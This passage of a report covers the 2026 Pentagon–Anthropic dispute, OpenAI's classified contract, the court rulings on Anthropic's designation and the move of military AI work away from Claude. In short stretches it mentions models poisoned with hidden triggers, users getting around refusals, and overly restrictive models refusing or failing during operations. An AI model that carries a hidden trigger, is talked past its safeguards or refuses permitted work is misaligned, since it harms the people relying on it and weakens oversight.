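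The exclusion of intelligence agencies would reduce this problem, because agencies like the NSA collect much of this material. But OpenAI said the department had "affirmed" the exclusion, and it is not in the two sentences OpenAI quoted from the contract. Intelligence staff also work in ordinary military commands, which the exclusion does not appear to cover.

OpenAI said its models could not power fully autonomous weapons because its deployment was cloud-only and such weapons would require "edge" deployment, meaning a copy of the model on the weapon or a device near it. This is true of a weapon that has to work without a connection. Ukrainian intelligence, for example, has described a Russian drone, the V2U, that reportedly uses onboard software to choose and attack targets even when radio control is impossible.

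A weapon with a working connection could take instructions from a model in the cloud. Just Security expects that autonomy may increasingly lie in networks of connected systems rather than single weapons. Cloud-only deployment rules out only some autonomous weapons and makes others less practical, so OpenAI's statement that such use "cannot happen" is too confident.

OpenAI kept "full discretion" over its "safety stack", the software and training that limit what its models will do. The stack includes classifiers, programs that check requests or answers for signs of prohibited use. The company also promised not to supply models without safety training. Engineers with security clearances would help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers would be "in the loop". OpenAI did not say whether these employees could block a use or only advise against it.

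OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. Its technical controls may well be stronger, but neither its contract nor Anthropic's original one is public. Anthropic wanted a flat prohibition on autonomous weapons, while OpenAI accepted one that depends on the department's own rules. OpenAI said it had waited to take on classified work until its safeguards were ready, but it did not mention any government test of its models' behavior before the department signed.

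### The "minimal refusal rates" document

A document the government later released raised doubts about how far the department wanted to keep those safeguards. The document, numbered P00003, is an amended version of OpenAI's 2025 contract that The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit. Its tasks include testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". The document defines these as models made for national security that "have minimal refusal rates".

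It does not describe the problems or list the requests that the models should stop refusing. Khlaaf thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". The department may instead have mainly wanted fewer unnecessary refusals when staff work with classified material, as Anthropic had offered with Claude Gov. But the definition is not limited to unnecessary refusals, and taken literally it covers requests that a model ought to refuse.

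Whether OpenAI agreed to this text is disputed:

1. On February 6, 2026, OpenAI and the government signed a separate paper indicating that OpenAI agreed to the contents of P00003.
2. The Intercept asked for final contracts only, and the government released P00003 without marking it as a draft.
3. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed and executed version.
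4. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told it to disregard the confirmation.
5. Days after that, the lawyer said the document was not the final version. The government would send the correct one but could not say when.

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company had "never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates.'" According to Evans, the department proposed the phrase in an earlier draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the department removed it. Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesperson, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI." Bliss's denial is narrower, because it would still be true if the phrase had appeared in a contract that was later replaced.

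Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested that the document might be a draft and promised to explain how it had passed several reviews as a final contract. He then stopped answering The Intercept's questions.

The February 6 paper is good evidence that OpenAI agreed to some version of P00003, but it does not show what text that version contained. A mistake in the release is plausible, since agencies handling hundreds of pages sometimes send the wrong file. The government could resolve this by publishing the signed text. Evans's account confirms that the department asked for models with minimal refusal rates, so nobody disputes that part.

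The version OpenAI signed on February 27 has the same "Mission Models" heading, but the government blacked out everything under it. OpenAI said the next day that it was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work. That position would still allow it to reduce refusals that it did not consider key safeguards.

### Limits by contract, training and monitoring

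Anthropic had put its two limits in both its contracts and Claude, according to Fortune. OpenAI relied on contract terms, safety training and monitoring. To see how these differ, suppose an officer gives a model on a classified network purchased phone-location records and asks it to list the Americans who attended a protest.

Under OpenAI's March terms, the request would breach the contract. But the contract cannot stop the model from answering, and OpenAI can enforce it only if somebody notices the breach. The company said it could terminate the agreement over a violation, but that may be difficult in practice because Michael had told CBS News that no company would remove software the department was using until the department had an alternative. The advantages of a contract are that both sides agree to the limits beforehand and that a clause cannot wrongly block a request during an operation.

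Training can make the model refuse a request immediately, without anyone monitoring it, but the model has only the information it is given. If the officer uploads a list of device numbers and asks which ones were near a certain square at noon, the model may not detect that the devices belong to protesters. It might also refuse a legitimate request that looks similar, such as one to find missing soldiers by their phones. Determined users can often get around refusals too, as the US AI Safety Institute found when it tested Claude in 2024.

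Michael's fear that a model would refuse a request during a fight was mainly about training and safety software. A company could sign an "all lawful purposes" contract and still supply a model that refuses lawful requests, which helps explain why the department would also want minimal refusal rates.

Monitoring can catch patterns that refusing individual requests would miss. A classifier could flag repeated searches of location data, and a cleared employee could then ask the officer what they were for. But this requires the company to see some of the military's classified work. If the company can change its filters at any time, it can also change which requests get through, and Michael objected to that kind of power.

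Trump sided with Michael in a June memorandum. It requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system they depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. It is unclear whether a classifier that blocks one request would count as preventing use. If it does, OpenAI may need permission for some of the safety updates that its contract had left to its discretion. A company that enforced its own limits too often could also lose its government work, because the memorandum directs agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year.

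## The ban on Anthropic and the court rulings on it

On February 27, 2026, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately. He gave agencies that relied on it, such as the Defense Department, six months to phase it out. In the same Truth Social post, he threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition.

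A little over an hour later, Hegseth told his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as accounting.

After the two posts, Hegseth made two formal designations on March 3, each under a different law. Anthropic learned of them the next day. The posts and designations made four measures in total.

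| Measure | Legal basis | Whom it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | The post cited no law | All federal agencies | San Francisco court blocked it |
| Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic | None, as government lawyers later conceded | All companies that do business with the military | San Francisco court struck it down |
| First designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a 2011 law | Suppliers of the department's national security systems | San Francisco court struck it down |
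| Second designation | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, a 2018 law | The department's information systems, including contractors' work on them | In force |

### What the two laws require

Congress wrote the 2011 law because it feared that foreign spies or other enemies would tamper with technology bought on a global market. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The defense secretary can exclude a supplier that poses this risk from contracts and subcontracts for those systems, but not from other agencies' work or contractors' unrelated business.

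The secretary must first consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. The secretary must also tell Congress which alternatives the department considered. The department's regulations also require a risk assessment by the undersecretary for intelligence.

The 2018 law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, is broader. It applies across federal procurement, according to the law firm Jones Walker, though Hegseth used it only for his own department. It covers information technology in general and refers to sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so officials do not have to show that a supplier is an adversary. They must still find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. They must normally give the company notice and a chance to respond before excluding it, but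 Hegseth used an exception for urgent national security cases, which lets officials act first and hear the company afterwards.

### The department's reasons

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the evidence. In it, Judge Rita Lin examined the department's file. The department's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the undersecretary who had negotiated with Anthropic. He completed it on March 2, one business day after Hegseth announced the decision.

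Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or "backdoors". He also argued that the company's contract limits gave it an "operational veto". He said the risk had grown because Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations, had become hostile in the press, and had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation.

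The file has little to support these claims. Michael later said that the "approval role" referred to a December 2025 meeting where Anthropic said the department would have to call in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. If that is accurate, it was a real operational problem, though a contract could have dealt with it. The claim that Anthropic questioned an operation refers to a comment one of its executives made to a software supplier. The company took no action, and Amodei told the department he did not object to the use.

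The department also skipped required steps. Hegseth asserted that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but neither the file nor his six identical letters to congressional committees discuss any. Michael wrote the risk assessment himself, although the regulations assigned it to the undersecretary for intelligence. He said that reorganizations in 2025 had made his office responsible for assessing AI suppliers. The department may have worked that way in practice, but it had not changed the regulation. The arrangement also meant that Michael was assessing whether Anthropic was dangerous while negotiating with it.

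### How much control Anthropic had over Claude

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, responded to the technical claims in a declaration. He said the company hands over a finished model and afterwards cannot see the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts risk scores, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. To update Claude, the department has to replace it with a new model.

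Before that happens, the department and its cloud companies test the new model. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with set baselines and with human answers. The supplier's account of this testing is the clearest public evidence that the department tests how models behave on its systems as well as whether the systems protect data. The account includes no results or passing scores, but the government did not dispute it and relied on it in its own brief.

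The government's explanation changed during the case. On March 17, Michael declared that Anthropic would probably alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers said that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They now feared that Anthropic would secretly "poison" a future model, meaning train it to misbehave.

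Testing might not catch a poisoned model, because a developer could train it to behave normally until a particular trigger appears. According to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), government lawyers argued that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" for the department to evaluate like hardware. But that argument applies to every developer, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The only difference left was the government's distrust of Anthropic.

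### The San Francisco case

Anthropic sued in San Francisco on March 9, and on March 26 Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under the 2011 law. Lin wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about the chain of command. Lin found that the measures looked like punishment, and therefore like "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called the ruling "a disgrace" and claimed it contained dozens of factual errors. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency order to suspend the ruling.

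Lin issued the final judgment on August 27. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

Government lawyers argued that it would have. In their view the dispute was about a contract term, and the department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin disagreed for several reasons:

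- The department had accepted Anthropic's limits for two years. During that time it cleared the company for Top Secret work after an 18-month review.
- Nobody in the department had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public.
- Hegseth's post attacked the company's "rhetoric" and "ideology", and Michael's memo listed its conduct in the press as a reason the risk had grown.
- The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

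The judgment also mentions that agencies, including the National Security Agency, later began using Anthropic's new Mythos model, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

The government's case on motive is somewhat stronger than Lin allowed. Hegseth threatened the designation and tied it to the contract term on February 24, two days before Amodei's public refusal. Anthropic might well have received some kind of designation even if it had refused privately. But the refusal alone would not explain why Trump extended the ban to agencies with no military role, or why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all.

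Lin also ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no warning or chance to respond. A short exchange could have corrected Michael's mistake about the company's access to deployed models. Lin held that the 2011 law targets covert sabotage, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The judgment does not require the department to buy Claude, nor does it prevent the department from lawfully ending its contracts.

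### The Washington case

The San Francisco court could not review the other designation, because the 2018 law sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic also filed a challenge there on March 9 and asked the court to suspend the designation while it considered the case.

Three judges refused Anthropic's request on April 8 but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the department obtains AI during an active military conflict. The department then reconsidered the designation, evidently without withdrawing it, and the court combined Anthropic's second petition with the first.

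At the hearing on May 19, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, sharply criticized Hegseth's decision (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on September 25 by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Rao joined him. They reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also cited a disagreement between the company and the department over whether their contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing operation overseas. The majority concluded that the department had "ample support" for treating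 Claude as a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

Katsas described the danger as "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). He left it to the president and the secretary to weigh that danger against the dangers of unrestricted AI.

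Anthropic's evidence that it cannot reach a deployed model does not refute this argument, because a model keeps its trained refusals on any network. But the argument is weaker as a reason to exclude the company, because refusals are easier to find in testing than a hidden trigger, and the department could have rejected any version that refused too much. Lin's judgment describes only one refusal problem, which occurred in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

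The wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement between the courts. A developer that openly restricts its model is easier to describe as "any person" who might manipulate a system than as "an adversary". The courts also disagreed on constitutional questions, which do not depend on that wording. Katsas and Rao found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. They also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion.

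According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Henderson dissented over the 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk. The Clearinghouse writes that Henderson thought Anthropic did meet the definition, but it probably meant "did not", since the majority held that Anthropic met the definition.

### What the ruling means for other suppliers

Every leading developer regularly replaces its models and trains them to refuse some requests. If this is enough to show a security risk, the defense secretary could designate any of these developers. The ruling permits a designation but does not require one, so in practice much depends on whether the secretary trusts the company.

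OpenAI has more influence over its models on classified networks than Anthropic had, because its February agreement leaves it in control of its safety software. If OpenAI changed a filter, the model could start refusing a task it had performed the day before. Anthropic could not cause such a change in a deployed Claude. OpenAI is safer from designation mainly because it accepted "all lawful purposes". A later court could limit the ruling to suppliers that reject a term the department considers essential, but OpenAI might become one of those suppliers if it ever enforced its own limits against the department's wishes.

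The ruling therefore gives suppliers a reason to weaken safeguards that the department dislikes. A supplier now risks more than a lost contract if officials decide that it has too much control. The department has a legitimate interest in knowing what a model will refuse and in approving changes beforehand. It could meet much of that interest by testing each version and requiring notice of updates, but its file contains no discussion of such less intrusive measures.

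Congress could also narrow the secretary's power. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of a July hearing, a pending defense bill would bar the department from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms.

### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with earlier decisions and with Lin's judgment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

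A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a brief in support, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines and former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. They called the department's reasons a pretext, because the punishment appeared on social media before the paperwork existed, and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*).

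The former officials also argued that the department should have examined the risks of the two uses Anthropic refused. Michael's memo concerned the danger of a model that refuses too much, and a full assessment would have compared it with the danger of one that refuses too little. They added that no other court could revisit the ruling, because Congress gave cases under the 2018 law to the D.C. Circuit alone. The Supreme Court can still review the ruling, however.

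The Pentagon said it does not comment on pending litigation. There is no public sign that the government has answered the petition, but federal appeals rules allow an answer only if the court asks for one.

In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending in late November, and the court does not appear to have decided it by early December.

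Until the court does, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force. It bars the Defense Department from using Claude in its information systems and bars contractors from building Claude into those systems or using it in their work for the department. It does not bind civilian agencies or prevent a contractor from using Claude in unrelated business. A company may still struggle to separate the two kinds of work, and lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*).

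## Replacing Claude on classified networks, March to November 2026

The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but Claude was already part of software that officers used every day. Replacing Claude took more than six months. The United States went to war with Iran the day after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude.

### What a model does inside the Maven Smart System

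By early 2026, staff on classified networks could use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud or Claude through Palantir's software. Claude mattered more in operations because it worked with Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven puts satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and written reports on one map, so officers don't have to search each source separately.

The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Capital Brief, citing The Washington Post, reported that Maven drew on a vast amount of classified data to suggest targets in Iran in real time and rank them by priority.

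The department has not published the procedure its staff follow. The table below combines the press reports with the usual steps for approving a strike, using a suspected missile depot as an example.

| Step | What the software and the model can do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Put new images, signals and reports about a district on the map | Which places and questions matter |
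| Summarizing | Condense 200 reports into a page, with links to the originals | Whether the sources are reliable and up to date |
| Finding points of interest | Suggest that a warehouse is a depot because its truck traffic resembles that of known depots | Whether to propose it as a target |
| Proposing options | Rank the proposed targets and match them with available aircraft and missiles | Whether a strike would be lawful and how much harm to civilians to expect |
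| Approving | Assemble the file | Whether to strike, which is the commander's decision |

The model never gives an order, but it influences what the commander sees. If the summary calls a site a military compound and leaves out that one building now has its own wall and entrance, everyone who reads only the summary will repeat the mistake. Someone will have to open the original images to catch it.

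Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that AI was not picking the targets and described targeting as a process. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports him saying that 50 people once needed two weeks to plan 1,000 strikes for a single day, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours.

If the 50 people worked eight hours a day for ten days, they spent an average of four hours on each strike. One person who plans 1,000 strikes in four hours has about 14 seconds for each. Other officers may check the targets before or after the planning, so a target may get much more human attention. But someone needs time to do those checks, because a planner cannot compare a summary with the original images in 14 seconds.

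### Venezuela and Iran

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Axios and The Wall Street Journal reported in February that the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir's software. Both relied on unnamed sources, and neither established what Claude did, which could have been as routine as summarizing reports beforehand. The public parts of the records in Anthropic's lawsuits mention a disagreement over Claude's use in an overseas operation but do not show whether it was this one.

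The evidence is stronger for the war with Iran, which began on February 28. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) cites a CBS News report, based on unnamed sources, that the military was using Claude there. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used Claude for purposes including "target identification".

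On March 17 Cameron Stanley, who ran the CDAO, came close to confirming that the military was using Claude in the war. Stanley discussed how long it would take to start replacing the Anthropic products used in Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), but did not describe what the products did.

Trump's order allowed this use because it gave the military six months to phase Claude out, and Anthropic did not object. Amodei said it was a priority that troops not be "deprived of important tools in the middle of major combat operations", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). But the department was relying on Claude in combat while telling a court that Anthropic might sabotage it.

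### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175. As of June, the United States had not officially admitted harming civilians there, saying only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a nearby base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's military. Polskie Radio, citing The New York Times, reported that the school had once belonged to the base but had been separate since 2016.

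Hegseth said in March that the department was still investigating and that the United States never targets civilians. Central Command would not comment on whether AI had played a role. The department had still not published the investigation in late October, so what the public knows about its findings comes from leaks.

Bloomberg published the most detailed account in September, citing officials involved in the internal review. Despite its title, Erfan's summary of that account, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), says investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts as well as overreliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired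 general who once led Central Command, said he believed a person made the final decision.

Maven contains several kinds of software, so its recommendation of this target does not show that Claude was involved. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike, he said he did not know. This is consistent with the company's statement in court that it cannot see the department's prompts. Without that access, Anthropic could not have monitored whether the department kept to the company's limits, and would have had to rely on Claude's refusals or on someone reporting a violation.

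Anthropic fought for limits on fully autonomous weapons and on surveillance of Americans. Neither would have prohibited the Iran school strike if a commander approved the target. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, in which people remain formally in charge.

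A different model might not have helped, because any model would have reached a similar conclusion from old images that showed one military compound. Central Command later tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. This could work if the AI compares a target file with newer, independent sources, such as public maps that mark schools, but it would help much less if the AI only rereads the same file.

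### The agreements of May 1

On May 1, 2026, the department announced agreements with seven companies to put their AI on its classified networks: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Reflection (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). SpaceX owns xAI. Nvidia is best known for its chips but also publishes the Nemotron models, and Reflection is a startup that builds open-source models.

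The agreements covered Impact Levels 6 and 7, though the department's published guide has no Level 7. Martin described both levels as going up to Secret, but the department may use "IL7" for more sensitive networks.

The only condition Martin reported was "lawful operational use", which resembles the "all lawful purposes" language that Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI had already published the limits in its February agreement. The department's announcement did not make clear whether the other six companies had negotiated their own limits.

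The contract papers released to The Intercept leave much of this unclear. OpenAI's amendment of February 27, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "definitely rushed", has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government blacked out its entire text. The section could describe how OpenAI monitors its models, how the department supervises OpenAI, or both. The released papers from xAI and Google have no such section, but they don't include the companies' agreements for classified networks, which The Intercept was still waiting for in September. The missing section therefore shows little about how much oversight Google and xAI have now.

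OpenAI's amendment also allows the company's engineers to work at the combatant commands, which run military operations, and help staff there use its models. An engineer working beside the users could notice misuse or recurring errors that the company would not see from its own offices, but would also be under pressure to make the system do what the command wants.

If Nvidia or Reflection gives the department an open model's weights, government experts can examine and test the model in ways that Anthropic did not allow with Claude. The developer also can't withdraw the model or change it without the department's permission. One risk is that the department could retrain the model, without the developer's knowledge, to refuse fewer requests.

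On the day of the announcement, Emil Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk. He called its Mythos model, which is unusually good at hacking, "a separate national security moment".

### Moving the work to other models

The department could not replace Claude immediately. In March, Stanley expected to need more than a month just to begin the transition. By early April, generals and combatant commanders were calling small defense AI startups, according to Stone's *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems.

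Software built around one model can't adjust to a replacement's differences the way a person switching chatbots can. Suppose a tool uses Claude to extract the coordinates of every building mentioned in an intelligence report, then plots them on a map. Claude's replacement might use a different coordinate format, round the numbers or guess a location that the report doesn't give. A different format would probably cause an obvious failure, but rounding or guessing could put a marker on the wrong building without producing an error message.

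Engineers therefore have to check several things again when they replace the model:

- whether the instructions written for Claude still produce the intended answers;
- whether other software can read the new model's output;
- how often the new model makes mistakes on the same tasks, and whether they are the kind of mistakes that users have learned to look for;
- which requests it refuses, and which it now accepts that Claude refused;
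- whether multi-step agents still choose the right tools and stop at the right point.

According to Anthropic, the department already tested each new version of Claude on a set of prompts. It could have used those prompts to compare Claude with its replacements, but it has not published such a comparison or said how accurate a new model had to be before taking over a task.

On September 10, Michael said that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved and that the department would finish by the end of the month. He said all the work on Maven and Palantir's other software had moved "months ago". He did not say what the 90 percent referred to. If he was counting users, a few small but important systems might not have moved yet.

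Trump's six-month deadline passed on August 27 with the replacement unfinished, although a court had blocked his order in March. It is less clear whether the department met its own target. Sankar said on October 11 that the Pentagon's Anthropic models had "already been replaced" with no operational impact, but he gave no completion date and may have meant only the models in Palantir's software. Michael had said a month earlier that the replacement there was finished. The department does not appear to have announced that it finished replacing the models elsewhere.

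The department also kept using Anthropic's products while it replaced Claude. The National Security Agency, which is part of the department, still had permission to use Mythos in August, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). NSA officials argued that finding and patching weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems would be much harder without it. A recently departed official said giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament". It is unclear whether Michael counted this use among the work still to be moved.

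### The letters to contractors

Military contractors received conflicting instructions. Some had started cutting ties with Anthropic in early March. In mid-July the Air Force wrote to many of the largest contractors, giving them until September 1 to remove Anthropic's products from all software they used for weapons and control systems. A company that failed to comply would risk all its Pentagon business. Within a month, the same contractors learned they could ignore the instruction for now.

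The reversal probably reduced the risk of hasty changes. A contractor with about six weeks to remove Claude from control software might have skipped some of the necessary testing. But contractors that acted quickly may have paid for a replacement they didn't yet need.

The Air Force had suspended its deadline, but the designation under the 2018 law was still in force. The appeals court upheld that designation on September 25, Reuters reported, and contractors again had good reason to keep Claude out of their work for the department. There is no public sign that the Air Force has set a new deadline.

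The designation still allows unrelated business with Anthropic. In an interview reported on November 1, Palantir's chief technology officer said the company continued to work with Anthropic and did not regret it (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*).

### Was relying on one model a mistake?

Michael argued that the department would have been wrong to depend on a single model even if it had never quarreled with Anthropic, because the best model changes every few months and troops would suffer if their only supplier fell behind. Vincent quoted Michael as saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok "way faster than both".

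The general argument for using several suppliers is right, because a single supplier can raise its prices, have an outage or refuse a contract term. The department's slow start in March showed how few options it had. With several models, an analyst can also check an answer by putting the same question to two of them and looking more closely where they disagree. This doesn't catch every error, since two models given the same outdated image may make the same mistake.

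But Michael's point does not justify the speed of the change. The department could have added OpenAI's and Google's models while keeping Claude, and moved each task once a new model had matched Claude's results. It did this to some extent, since Claude stayed in use for months during the transition. But the designation required the department to remove Claude even from tasks where it was still the most accurate model, and the department could not easily keep it as a fallback if a replacement failed.

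Michael's evidence for the replacements is also weak. Officers can easily tell which model is faster and more pleasant to use, but they often cannot tell which one left an important report out of a summary. Grok's speed does not make up for this if the deployed version also tends to carry out harmful requests, as GSA's testers reportedly found an unprotected version did.

Having several models also means more testing. Sankar said that people building applications on Palantir's software choose among models from xAI, OpenAI and Google and open models such as Nemotron. They can pick the best model for each task, but a department with four models and 50 applications has up to 200 combinations to test, and has to test again when a developer releases a new version. An unnamed Pentagon official said the department had recently integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release,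 far faster than Hegseth's 30-day target. The official did not say whether this was on a classified network or what testers had checked in that time.

### Maven becomes permanent and the CDAO becomes the Super Intelligence Office

By mid-April, while the department was still replacing Claude, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg had directed staff to make Maven a program of record, meaning a permanent program with its own place in the budget. All the services had to adopt it by September 2026, according to Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate*. Officials briefed on the decision reportedly believed that targeting in the Iran campaign, even counting the Minab strike, had been better than it would have been without Maven. The department has not released the data needed to check this.

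A program of record can be easier to oversee than an experiment because Congress can see its budget each year and the department's independent testing office may examine it, though Hegseth had cut that office's staff by half. Oversight also depends on knowing who runs the program, which had become harder to find out by November.

In September, Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in their official documents, websites and job titles. The CDAO, which manages Maven, became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the White House wanted the term to show its commitment to advancing the technology faster than America's adversaries. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that far exceed human abilities, but the order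 neither referred to such a breakthrough nor changed existing AI regulations. Stanley, who still led the office, said its programs and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted".

The office then redesigned its website, and by late November the leadership page listed only Stanley and the principal deputy, Andy Mapes. Earlier versions had named other officials and positions. An unnamed source told Vincent that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer directed the Maven program and that several other senior posts were empty. DefenseScoop had reported the appointment of a new Maven director as recently as August.

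Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directed Maven or describe the office's other senior positions. Vincent reported no security explanation from the department, though there can be good security reasons to withhold the names of people who work on targeting software. Savan Kong, the department's former chief experience officer, considered reorganizations normal but said that who runs a program like Maven "isn't a minor detail". Without that information, contractors, members of Congress and the troops who use the software would not know whom to hold responsible for it.

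## Civilian agencies in 2026: rules for use, contract terms and new deals

Chatbots became ordinary office software in civilian agencies while the Defense Department was replacing Claude. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees in 2025. During 2026 those agencies had to meet OMB's deadline for high-impact safeguards, respond to the ban on Anthropic and work with GSA's new contract terms.

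### The 2025 inventory

Most civilian agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year. OMB's combined list for 2025 has 3,611 uses, compared with 1,757 in 2024, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). That is an increase of 105 percent. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives a smaller increase, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,100, so the two outlets probably used different versions of the 2024 list.

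Some of the growth comes only from better reporting. NASA reported 425 uses, up from 18, mainly because it started listing research projects. Most of the uses across the government were still pilots or plans, and agencies had already retired about 9 percent of them.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reported the most uses, 447. Two of its tools look for job descriptions and grants that conflict with President Trump's orders against diversity programs. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) listed 367, including software that summarizes clinical data and a voice bot for its call centers.

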